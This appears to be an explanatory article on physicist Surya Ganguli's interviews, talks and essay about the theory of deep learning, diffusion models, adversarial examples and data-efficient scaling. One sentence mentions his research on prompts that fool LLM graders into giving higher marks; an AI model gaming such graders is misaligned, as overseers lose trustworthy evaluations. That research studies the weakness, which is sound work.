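# Surya Ganguli's podcast interviews on the physics of learning and NeuroAI

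## Who is Surya Ganguli, and where are his views recorded?

Surya Ganguli is an associate professor of applied physics at Stanford University who studies how networks of simple units, whether brain cells or pieces of software, come to see, remember and reason. He trained as a string theorist, moved into neuroscience, and in 2015 co-wrote the paper that introduced diffusion models, the method behind many of today's AI image generators. He has given podcast interviews since 2017. In those with transcripts, he argues fairly consistently that AI works but nobody has a proper scientific account of why, that it needs far more data and electricity than a brain does, and that neuroscientists and AI researchers could help each other.

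### From string theory to neural networks

Ganguli went to MIT intending to study artificial intelligence, which at the time mostly meant symbolic reasoning, where computers manipulated symbols according to rules written by programmers. In *Mind in the mirror*, a Stanford profile, Morrison writes that Ganguli asked during a lecture whether computer scientists shouldn't be trying to reverse engineer the brain, since that is where intelligence comes from. Ganguli remembers the professor answering, "Ignore the brain. It'll just confuse you."

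Ganguli started taking whatever courses interested him and graduated with three majors, in mathematics, physics, and electrical engineering and computer science. MITCNC's *Surya Ganguli SB '98, MEng '98*, an alumni page, dates his degrees to 1998. According to a16z's *More About Surya*, he then earned a master's in pure mathematics and a doctorate in string theory at Berkeley, and did postdoctoral research in neuroscience at the University of California, San Francisco. He runs the Neural Dynamics and Computation Lab at Stanford and has also worked as a researcher at Google and Meta.

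Ganguli moved from string theory to neuroscience, and other physicists had made similar moves before him. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, he points to John Hopfield, who in 1982 used the physics of magnets to explain how a network of neurons could store a memory and recall all of it from a fragment. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for the line of work that followed.

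Ganguli's best-known contribution also started from physics. Under the second law of thermodynamics, order decays, as when a drop of ink spreads through water and never re-forms. Ganguli and three co-authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Eric Weiss and Niru Maheswaranathan, wondered whether a learning system could reverse this decay. They took real images, added random noise a little at a time, and trained a network to undo each small step. Given only random noise, such a network can remove it step by step to produce an image that was not in its training set. Morrison traces DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney back to this idea, though other groups spent several more years making it work well enough for those products.

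### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a program made of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. One unit can do almost nothing alone, but enough of them, connected in layers with suitable weights, can label photographs or write paragraphs. A large model has billions of weights, too many to set by hand, so training sets them.

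Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network currently is, and this number is the *loss*. Take a large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Shown the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the word that really does come next, its loss on that word is −log *p*. A model that gave the right word a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

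new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Repeating this over trillions of words makes the model very good at predicting text. Developers then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to make it something people can use.

The phrase *physics of learning* comes from treating this process as movement across a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves the network downhill, much as the atoms in cooling matter shift into arrangements with lower energy. Physicists have spent decades working out what energy landscapes look like when billions of particles interact, and Ganguli is betting that much of their mathematics also applies to billions of weights.

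*NeuroAI* is a looser label for research that uses what we know about brains to improve AI or uses AI to study brains. Ganguli does both and often moves between them within one answer.

### The podcast interviews

The earliest interview dates from 26 June 2017, when Inscopix, which makes miniature microscopes for neuroscience, opened a podcast series with him. Milton (2017), the host, lists the subjects in *Podcast with Theoretical Neuroscientist Surya Ganguli*: why he studies theoretical neuroscience, neural circuits, how to define neuron types by what they do, the huge datasets then arriving, and the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration. AI comes up mainly in connection with what machine learning has taught neuroscientists. Inscopix gives neither a transcript nor a running time. Milton also writes that the brain "transcends language" and that understanding it takes mathematics,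 which is her wording but may well be what Ganguli told her.

Two years later he spent 53 minutes with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on the podcast *Behind the Tech*. The show's page, *Surya Ganguli* (2019), gives the release date as 23 May 2019 and has a short blurb but no transcript. The best written record is *Stanford's Surya Ganguli Joins Microsoft CTO, Kevin Scott, on His Podcast* (2019), a notice from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where Ganguli was already an associate director. The topics it lists include energy-efficient AI, catastrophic forgetting (a network's habit of losing an old skill while it learns a new one), unsupervised learning, and systems that learn from much less data, as people do. So he was already talking about data and energy more than three years before ChatGPT came out, though the notice doesn't include what he argued about them.

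Ganguli's appearance on *Brain Inspired*, Paul Middlebrooks's neuroscience podcast, was on a teaching panel, not in a long interview about his ideas. The 59-minute episode, *BI NMA 04*, was released on 6 August 2021 in a series made with Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience. Ganguli, Amita Kapoor and Lyle Ungar discussed their experience with the basics of deep learning, or neural networks with many layers: linear networks, the programming library PyTorch, multi-layer perceptrons (the simplest layered networks), optimization, and regularization (ways to stop a network from merely memorizing its examples). The episode page has no transcript. Middlebrooks does not seem to have interviewed Ganguli alone. A 2025 episode mentions Ganguli, but only because he was a doctoral adviser to the guest, Aran Nayebi, according to the transcript from The Transmitter (2025).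 The panel shows that Ganguli teaches this material, but it is poor evidence for his views on where AI should go.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) released "Interpretability and the AI 'Clear Box'" on 10 October 2023 (a16z, *The Raising Health Podcast*). In the episode, Ganguli talks with Vijay Pande, who founded the firm's Bio + Health investing team. They talk about whether the "black box" of AI could become a clear one, about humans augmented by AI, and about where people might keep an edge. This episode page also has a summary but no transcript. The next day, Pande (2023) announced in *Surya Ganguli, Bio + Health Venture Partner* that Ganguli was joining the team, and sent readers to the podcast to hear from him. Because Pande was introducing a new colleague, he was unlikely to ask hard questions.

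The May 2024 interview on *From Our Neurons to Yours* is the most useful one for learning what Ganguli thinks. It runs only 27 minutes, but Nicholas Weiler's *Neuroscience and AI* provides a full transcript. Weiler hosts the show for Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, and Ganguli belongs to the institute's theory center, so this interview is friendly too. Weiler does challenge him a little, objecting that evolution gave humans a long head start, which might explain why they need so little data. He also asks what anyone gains by replacing a brain they don't understand with a model they don't understand. Ganguli answers both points at some length. They also discuss power consumption, a model of the retina, and experiments that write patterns of activity into a mouse's brain.

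Even a full transcript can contain errors. In a passage about flashing lights in Weiler's transcript, Ganguli describes how the retina reacts when the experimenter "emits" a flash. He plainly said "omits", since he is explaining that the retina responds to a flash that never came.

A second a16z episode, Ganguli, Liu and colleagues (2024), *AI at the Intersection of Bio*, also has a transcript. In the episode, released on 13 August 2024, Ganguli, Pande and the investor Bowen Liu discuss AI for drug discovery for half an hour. The conversation is narrower, but it includes one of Ganguli's blunter remarks about deep learning, that it is "more of an art than a science". In May he had told Weiler that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. In August he gave the same figure for GPT-4, a later model trained on far more text. The two claims can't both be right, so his written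 work is the safer source for numbers.

### The talks and the essay

Three later statements cover what the podcasts leave out. Ganguli gave *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*, a talk for a general audience, at TEDAI San Francisco on 22 October 2024. He opened by complaining that "we understand almost nothing about how" AI works.

On 19 February 2026, Ganguli gave a keynote in a fifteen-minute slot at an AI summit in India. He organized it around data efficiency, energy efficiency, and what he calls melding brains and machines. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026) covers the talk in a summary, a longer report and a transcript, all of them rough. The transcript repeats one sentence about controlling a mouse more than a dozen times. The report attributes a joke about an exam at the end to the moderator, though it is Ganguli's in the transcript, and adds words to it that do not appear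 there. Where the two differ, the transcript deserves more trust.

The *Daedalus* essay, from the same winter, is the most careful version of his views and the one to check the others against. It adds a fourth strand that Weiler's interview doesn't cover, running brain-like algorithms on quantum hardware made of atoms and light. Its endnotes make his claims easy to trace. At least eleven of the thirty or so cite papers that Ganguli co-wrote, so he is often summarizing his own results.

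The dates matter because his description of AI has changed, and his remarks in the 2024 interviews describe the models of that year. In May 2024 he told Weiler, speaking of long-range planning, "But you are better than LLMs at it. I can guarantee that." That October he told the TEDAI audience that AI did not yet do the deep logical reasoning people can do. In the 2026 essay he lists reasoning among AI's capabilities and says the human advantage lies in learning from little data, running on little power, not making silly mistakes, and discovering ideas as new as quantum mechanics.

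### His commercial interests

Ganguli's job at a16z was to advise the investing team and the companies it had invested in, including Inductive Bio, whose results he cited in the August 2024 episode. He was arguing that machine learning does badly on cases unlike its training data. Inductive Bio, he said, had compared its own physics-based method with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3 did better on the 50 most common binding molecules, each of which appears more than 100 times in the public database of protein structures, but the physics-based method was about 8% more accurate on the rest. The pattern is plausible and fits his general point well. Ganguli mentioned the a16z connection on air, but he was an a16z partner praising a portfolio company on an a16z podcast, so a listener should still want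 the comparison from someone with no stake in it.

Ganguli has since left the investment firm a16z and is now a venture partner at another, General Catalyst, according to *Surya Ganguli*, Schmidt Sciences' profile page for a research fellowship he won in 2025. He remains an associate professor at Stanford and an associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI.

The newer interest is a startup called Metamorphic, which Ganguli announced in the February 2026 keynote. According to Digital Watch, it will work with Stanford's Enigma project to extend "digital twins", models that predict how a brain circuit will respond, from the visual cortex to the entire primate brain. Metamorphic's *ML Research Engineer (Language)*, a job advertisement for a post in Palo Alto, describes the business as building large AI models trained on neural recordings, guided by the principles that make brains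 efficient and robust. That is very close to the research program Ganguli recommends in the *Daedalus* essay, whose author note lists his university posts but no company. He held these views long before the startup existed, so it is hardly the reason for them, but he now has a financial interest in the digital twins he says have a great future.

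## Why does he want a theory of systems that already work?

Ganguli wants a theory because people are starting to depend on AI systems that fail in ways nobody can predict. In the *Daedalus* essay, he writes that these systems have "large and mysterious surfaces of both capabilities and fragilities", and that science can barely explain either. He sees a "fierce urgency" in explaining them, since he thinks trustworthy AI depends on it.

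Other theorists agree that engineering has run ahead of theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that engineers still find most of their training methods by trial and error. This ignorance is odd because researchers can record every weight and every training step in a network, then run the training again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Ganguli told Morrison that the brain "is still much more of a black box than AI". But researchers lack a way to get from billions of known numbers to a statement about what the system will do.

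### Why physics?

A single water molecule isn't wet, and a single atom doesn't conduct electricity the way a metal does. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that explaining how such properties emerge from many simple parts is as fundamental as finding the smallest particles. Ganguli applies this argument to intelligence, which somehow emerges from units that aren't intelligent themselves.

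The borrowing began with spin glasses, odd magnetic materials with no practical use. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes how Hopfield used their physics to build a memory network. The network stores each memory at a low point in an energy landscape and recalls it by moving downhill to that point. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, worked out with colleagues the shape of such landscapes when they depend on enormous numbers of particles. Their mathematics can also be applied to the loss landscape, where it bears on a basic puzzle about training.

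### Why training rarely gets stuck

Training moves a neural network downhill in error, but it mostly doesn't stop at the first dip, where the network would still make plenty of mistakes. One might expect it to stop there, because a ball rolling down rugged hills soon stops in some high valley.

If the ground is level at a point and curves upward in every direction, the point is a minimum and the ball is stuck. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the point is a *saddle point*, like a mountain pass, and the ball can still roll down. If each of N directions curves upward with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 2^-N. That is 1 in 4 for a two-dimensional landscape, about 1 in 1,000 for N = 10, about 1 in 10^30 for N = 100, and far smaller for large networks, which have billions of directions.

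The coin flips are only an illustration, because in a real landscape the directions aren't independent and the odds change with height. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), which Ganguli co-wrote, relied on a more careful result that the physicists Bray and Dean had derived for random landscapes. In these landscapes, level points lie close to a curve on which the share of directions leading down rises with the loss. Points far from the curve become exponentially rare as N grows. A minimum has no direction leading down, so its loss is almost always close to the lowest in the landscape.

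A network's loss isn't a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the random theory's predictions held for a small, single-layer network. They trained it on shrunken versions of two standard image collections (handwritten digits and small color photographs), searched for level points, and measured the curvature around them. The points with higher loss did have more directions leading down. The spread of curvatures also shifted the way the theory predicts, though it didn't match exactly. This is decent evidence for a small network but only suggestive for a very large one.

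In the 2014 paper, Dauphin and colleagues were also less optimistic about saddle points than Ganguli is in his later essay, where they are good news because they "always provide a way down". The paper treated them as the main obstacle to training, since the ground around a saddle is often nearly flat and progress can slow until training looks finished. Dauphin and colleagues proposed an algorithm that divides each step by the size of the curvature in that direction, so that it moves faster across flat ground, and it beat standard methods on some networks. The two views are compatible, since a saddle can delay training without trapping it. Ganguli writes only that the idea "may play a key role" in explaining low training error.

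Since then theorists have become more interested in the path training takes. According to Simon and colleagues, training tends to steer away from sharply curved ground. In a narrow ravine, a step of fixed size overshoots and bounces from wall to wall, which gradually pushes the network toward wider ground. Larger steps make the effect stronger. In 2025 Cohen and co-workers showed that when realistic networks are trained on the whole dataset at every step, their path closely follows a simple rule of going downhill with a penalty for curvature. Nobody has fully extended the rule to the noisier methods used in practice, or explained why the optimizers Adam and Muon beat simpler ones on language models. The saddle-point argument helps explain why training doesn't fail, but not why the finished network does well on data it has never seen.

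### Diffusion models and where their new images come from

Diffusion models are a tool that AI researchers took from physics. Designers of generative models used to have to choose between simple probability distributions, which they could calculate with, and flexible ones, which could fit real images but required too much computation. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) showed how to avoid this choice in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. If noise spreads through an image in small enough steps, each step backward has the same mathematical form as a step forward. With ordinary bell-curve noise, the network then has to learn only the average and the spread of each backward step, which is a curve-fitting problem. Their modest tests used a spiral of points, strings of binary pulses, handwritten digits, small photographs, and textures such as tree bark.

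The method worked, but it left a puzzle, because a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would be useless. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin from this fact. At each step the network estimates the *score*, the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. For a finite training set, the ideal answer has an exact formula:

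score = 1/(1 − *a*) × the sum, over all training images, of *W* × (√*a* × training image − noisy picture)

Here *a* rises from 0 to 1 as the noise clears, and *W* is the probability that the noisy picture began as that training image. Each training image therefore pulls on the picture with strength *W*. As the picture gets closer to one of them, that image's *W* grows, until the picture becomes an exact copy of it. Real models sometimes copy training images but mostly produce new ones, so they must differ from the ideal answer in some useful way.

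Kamb and Ganguli trace the useful failure to two limits built into convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. *Locality* means that each step changes a pixel based only on the patch around it. *Equivariance* means that the same rule applies everywhere in the image. They solved for the best possible score under these limits and got nearly the same formula, with patches in place of whole images. Each patch moves toward a patch from some training image, independently of distant patches, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

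Their smallest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two, but a model limited to patches three pixels wide can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority of its own 3 × 3 neighborhood. There are exponentially many such patterns.

The theory has one adjustable quantity, the patch size at each stage, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrated against trained networks. The patch size starts large and shrinks as the picture sharpens. They then gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. Across two network designs and four collections of small images, the median *r*² (a score on which 1 is a perfect match) ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. The formula also reproduces mistakes, such as the three-legged trousers that networks trained on pictures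 of clothing sometimes produce. This happens because the late patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing that shapes one leg depends on how many others there are.

The fit is impressive, but it covers a narrow class of networks, and the images are tiny. For pictures of faces, one of the two designs better fit a version of the theory in which each pixel's position does matter, so the choice of version partly followed the data. Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another, and the theory rules this out. For a network with attention, the median match fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for the pure copying formula. By eye, the attention network often seems to carve a coherent object out of the mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention's role in this to future work.

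### What would count as understanding?

Ganguli borrows a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which people understand a system if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations govern the flow of fluids. Someone who could predict a flow only by having a computer solve them wouldn't really understand fluids. An experienced engineer can often say roughly what water will do without even knowing the equations.

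For a neural network, solving the equations means running the model. The patch theory passes the test for its small class of networks, because anyone who knows how narrow the late patches are can expect miscounted limbs before generating any pictures.

To get there for larger systems, Ganguli proposes *coarse-graining*, which physicists use when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by the position of each molecule. The most detailed description of a language model is the full list of its weights. A coarser one might keep only the groups of units that matter for a given behavior, and a still coarser one might be a single curve relating the model's error to its size. Each is simpler and less accurate than the one before. For Ganguli, understanding a system means being able to move between these levels and say which parts of the circuit matter for which behavior. So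 far this is a research program, and the essay doesn't carry it out for a language model, though it cites a new theory of how such models' error falls with more data.

Interpretability researchers also try to understand neural networks, by looking inside trained ones for parts that do recognizable jobs. Simon and colleagues, who include Kamb, compare this work to biology and their own to physics. They find interpretability still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgment, but concede that their own mathematics is too low-level to deal with meaning. They think the two fields need each other. For instance, interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a theory of training might show when that is true. Kamb and Ganguli took the physics approach to the patch theory, deriving it from two assumptions without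 dissecting a trained network in detail.

### Adversarial examples

The fragility Ganguli discusses most often is vulnerability to *adversarial examples*. Changing each color value in a photograph of a dog by no more than about 3 percent of its range, too little for a person to notice, can make a classifier label it an airplane. Researchers have known about this for more than a decade and haven't fixed it. Language models have similar weaknesses, and Ganguli has worked with Atsushi Yamamura on prompts that fool LLM graders into giving higher marks.

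Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between machine and human perception, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a system's goals or conduct depart from what people intend. They considered all the possible images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90 percent confidence, and estimated how many independent directions those images vary in. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the maximum is 3,072. For a standard network, the number was about 3,060. For real photographs of any one kind of thing, it was 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently labels as cats exponentially many images that no person would, and most of them look like television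 static. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, matched as vast a set of images to a string of random letters as to "a photo of a bedroom".

If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies very close to it, and a tiny change can move the picture into the region. In a simplified model where the regions are ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from few dimensions to all 3,072.

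Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks that resist attack to varying degrees. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had, though none had been trained to reduce that number. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, on a measure where real photographs have 10. In the best networks, the classes with the fewest dimensions (deer, dogs and horses) were the ones whose random samples sometimes looked like the right animal.

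The pattern is striking, but it is a correlation, and whatever makes a network robust may separately shrink its regions. The comparison with people is also a bit lopsided. It uses ordinary photographs to represent what people recognize, although a person would also recognize a cat in a sketch or through some static. Each of the network's samples starts as pure static and stops changing once the network is confident, so it probably keeps much of the static's variety. The gap is large enough that a fairer comparison would likely still show it, but the exact numbers are less reliable than the trend.

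### Does anyone need a theory?

Ganguli partly accepts the objection that AI has advanced without such a theory. Companies made models bigger, tested them, kept what worked, and got systems that write software and prove theorems. Where people can check the result, he writes, human understanding is "not strictly necessary (even if immensely helpful)". For example, people can check whether a proof is valid without knowing how the model found it.

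Tomaso Poggio, an MIT theorist who has studied learning in brains and machines for decades, grants even more in Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026). He compares AI today to electricity between 1800, when Volta invented the battery, and 1864, when Maxwell explained electromagnetism. Inventors built motors and generators during that time without really knowing what electricity was. Radio, television and radar came only after Maxwell and depended on his theory. Poggio hopes AI will follow the same course, though he expects a handful of principles, like the double helix in biology, rather than four equations like Maxwell's.

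Ganguli offers his own possible explanation of why networks need many layers. Approximating an arbitrary function of 1,000 variables could take something like 10^1000 adjustable numbers. But any function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time breaks down into small functions of a few variables each, and a deep network can represent that structure with far fewer numbers.

Still, when the host pressed him, Poggio said, "I don't have the good argument why theory should be important". He instead offered a version of Pascal's wager, in which it makes more sense to bet on a long period of people and machines working together than on machines soon taking over. He is also fairly sure that leading researchers at OpenAI would say they need no theory. His own career partly supports that view. He stayed with shallow networks for years, partly because he had a theory of them, and he now says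 he was wrong.

Simon and colleagues are more confident, and they make the better argument that theory already saves money. The best step size for training usually changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a huge model is expensive. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse the result on a large one. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and why it works so well on real ones is only partly understood. Simon and colleagues also address the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that AI is unlikely to solve the problem alone, though this is a guess, and that people overseeing AI will want a theory they can read.

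The empiricists are mostly right about the past, though diffusion models are a large exception. Their case is weakest on the problem Ganguli cares about most, because testing only shows how a system behaves on the inputs someone tried. Work on adversarial examples suggests that the untried inputs include exponentially many on which the system goes badly wrong, and nobody has the equivalent of a proof checker for those. A theory could help, though none yet does so for a large language model.

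### Alignment, self-improvement and open research

Ganguli writes little about alignment in the usual sense. In the essay, he calls for "trustworthy, robust AI systems aligned with human needs" but doesn't explain how to build them. Salvatore and colleagues go further and present their result as a cautionary tale. They suggest that getting an AI to act on human values across every possible input may be even harder than getting it to see properly, which researchers still can't do.

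Ganguli sounds enthusiastic about recursive self-improvement, where an AI's successes make it better at achieving more. His example is a language model that guesses the next step of a proof while a separate program checks each guess. The model then trains on the proofs it finds and gets better at guessing. He calls the idea "tantalizing" and possible in principle, and says the path from primordial chemistry to the human mind is perhaps its grandest example. The benefits he has in mind are new drugs, materials and computing devices, and he doesn't discuss loss of control in that discussion. He expects people to keep up because evolution gave them a strong drive to understand, which is a good reason to think they will try but doesn't show that they will succeed.

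The essay takes no position on regulation or on how governments should handle AI risk. He made his clearest political request at the end of the February 2026 keynote. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said that the science of intelligence must proceed in the open and with a long time horizon, that universities are an ideal place for it, and that it is "imperative to expand public investment" in academic work. Moments after announcing his own company, he also regretted that advances increasingly happen "behind closed doors at companies".

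## Why does AI need so much data, and can it need less?

Ganguli estimates that a person takes in about 100 million words of language, while a modern LLM trains on about 10 trillion, or 100,000 times as many. In the *Daedalus* essay, he writes that a person would need about 240,000 years to read an LLM's training data. That works out to roughly 114,000 words a day, or eight hours of steady reading.

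Ganguli used smaller numbers in earlier versions of the comparison. He told Weiler 20,000 years for GPT-3, and in the TEDAI talk he used 1 trillion words and 24,000 years. These numbers are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

### Is the comparison fair?

A child also sees, touches and moves, and a word count leaves out that experience. Ganguli grants this but doubts it explains much. He finds it unclear how watching more videos of scenes and objects could have taken people from Newton to Einstein in ten generations.

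That is a fair point about physics, but it overlooks the easier case of everyday objects. A toddler who has dropped a cup and watched it break knows things about cups that an LLM has to infer from text. In his reply, he also switches from one person to the whole of science. Modern physics was the work of a civilization, and if each person takes in 100 million words, 100,000 people take in 10 trillion between them.

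Weiler objected that the comparison also omits evolution. Ganguli answered that everything evolution passes on to a child has to come through DNA, which holds about 700 megabytes, or 600 million words by his conversion. Adding that to a lifetime of language gives 700 million words, still about 14,000 times fewer than an LLM gets.

He also argues that DNA holds far too little information to specify an adult brain's wiring, and the arithmetic supports this. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so listing them all would take more than 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

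This rules out people being born with the finished circuit. But evolution could instead have found a very good learner, whose recipe might be short even if finding it took enormous trial and error. Ganguli's own work supports this possibility. In the February 2026 keynote, which Digital Watch transcribed, he described simulated robots whose bodies evolved over generations. Later generations learned faster because their bodies were easier to control, though they inherited none of what their ancestors had learned. So the 100,000-fold gap is real as a count of words, but it overstates how much better a person learns from scratch.

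### What a power law costs

Suppose error falls as N^-0.1, where N is the amount of training data. Ten times the data leaves 10^-0.1, or 79%, of the error. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the data, and halving it again takes about a million times the original amount. If error instead fell exponentially with N, each halving would take the same number of additional examples, so if 1,000 more examples halved the error, the next 1,000 would halve it again.

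Ganguli used height and wealth to explain to Weiler the difference between exponential and power-law decline. Nobody meets a person twice their own height, because the number of very tall people falls off at least exponentially. Almost everyone can meet someone twice as rich, because wealth follows a power law. Even the richest person alive had only about twice as much as the fifteenth richest. Error that follows a power law has the same kind of long tail, so a lot of it always remains.

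The exponent in the example is close to a measured one. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), which Ganguli co-wrote, cites 0.095 for a large language model. The supply of text is also limited. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model trained on 10 trillion words could therefore be trained on ten times as much text, but not a hundred times as much.

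The slope may be steeper than it looks, though. Loss has a floor above zero, since some next words are a matter of chance. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out this floor can make the exponent look less than half its real size. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, two analyses that included the floor found exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. At an exponent of one third, halving the loss above the floor takes only eight times the data. Small drops in loss can also bring large gains on practical tasks, as Sorscher and colleagues themselves note.

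### Throwing away the easy examples

Ganguli blames the slow power law on repetition. After a billion random sentences, the next one adds very little. Sorscher and colleagues worked out what would happen if a learner skipped the repeats, which is called data pruning. They began with a perceptron, a one-unit network that sorts inputs into two classes by drawing a boundary between them.

In their model, a "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs and a "student" has to find the teacher's boundary. Examples close to the boundary are harder to classify than distant ones, but they show more precisely where it lies. They briefly train a rough student, use it to measure how close each example is to the boundary, keep the closest ones, and train a new student on those.

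With N random examples, the student's error falls as 1/N. Keeping only the hardest examples, as a fixed share of the pool, makes the error fall exponentially at first, but the rate then returns to 1/N. For the exponential fall to continue, the share kept must shrink as the pool grows, so that each example kept keeps adding about the same amount of information. When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the student needs a rough picture first. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves when each strategy is best.

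Sorscher and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs of house numbers, the small images of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. In all three, error fell faster than a power law as the pruned set grew. A vision model pretrained on other images needed only a tenth of CIFAR-10 to do as well as it did with the full set. Most existing scoring methods did badly on ImageNet, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without loss of performance. The researchers' own method did about as well as the best and needed no labels. It grouped similar images and counted those farthest from the center of their group as hard.

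Ganguli told Weiler that with well-chosen data, adding "a few more data points" can halve the error. This is true only if one counts the examples kept, not the growing pool they came from. Pruning saves training time, but someone still has to collect the whole pool. The scoring also has to be nearly perfect. In the perceptron model, if the rough student's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain, and the power law returns.

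Ayed and Hayou (2023) criticized such methods more harshly in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, arguing that they generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, where the exponential gains should appear. The hardest examples no longer resemble the data the model will be used on, so random selection often works better. Ayed and Hayou improved results by filling a tenth of the pruned training set with randomly chosen examples, but didn't claim that this beats the power law.

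### Does pruning work for language?

Pruning has helped language models a bit. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored web text by how badly an existing model predicted it. Training a new model on the text in the middle half of the scores improved its predictions by about 1% over using all the text, and the middle 30% did nearly as well. The saving is real but not exponential. Keeping the middle also worked better than keeping the text that was hardest to predict, probably because text that no model can predict is often junk.

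Mohri and colleagues found that even low-quality text can be useful. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token set of raw web text, keeping between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually helped larger models.

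However, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens might beat training on the output of one standard filter only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By their rule of thumb, that is more than 10,000 times the computation needed to train a trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens. Filtering will therefore remain useful for some time, mainly because it saves computing power.

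Developers can also use more computing power to reduce the amount of data they need. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a recipe that trains larger models on the same text repeatedly, applies regularization and combines several models. The standard approach would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match what this recipe achieves with 200 million tokens.

Small, carefully chosen datasets work best on a model that has already learned a lot. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) cites LIMO and s1, two compact sets of difficult problems that greatly improved models' reasoning. Those models had already been trained on a large part of the internet, so these results don't show that a model can learn language from little data.

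### Can the statistics of language predict the slope?

Pruning is meant to change the slope, but it doesn't explain why language models have the slope they do. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, including Ganguli, try to predict that slope from two measurements of the text.

The uncertainty about the next word shrinks as a reader sees more of the words before it, roughly as *n*^-γ for *n* words of context. Words also become less related as they get farther apart, with the strongest correlation between words *n* places apart shrinking as *n*^-β.

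A model can learn to use a distant word only if its training text is large enough for that correlation to stand out from chance. In a text of *P* words, chance fluctuations have a size of about *P*^-1/2. Setting the two equal gives the longest context the model can use, and putting that into the first measurement gives the loss:

usable context ∝ *P*^(1/(2β))

loss above the floor ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β))

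For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Doubling the usable context requires about 3.4 times as much text and reduces the loss by about a fifth. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using GPT-2 and LLaMA architectures on TinyStories and a GPT-2 architecture on WikiText. The measured slopes mostly agreed with the predictions. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths fall onto a single curve after rescaling. They very nearly do, which is less likely to happen by chance than one matching slope.

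The tests cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models handle 100,000 or more. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach, which seems to hold for these networks but wouldn't for shallow ones. The colored lines on the slide Ganguli showed his audience in India, which he called "experiments in modern LLMs", came from small models with modern designs.

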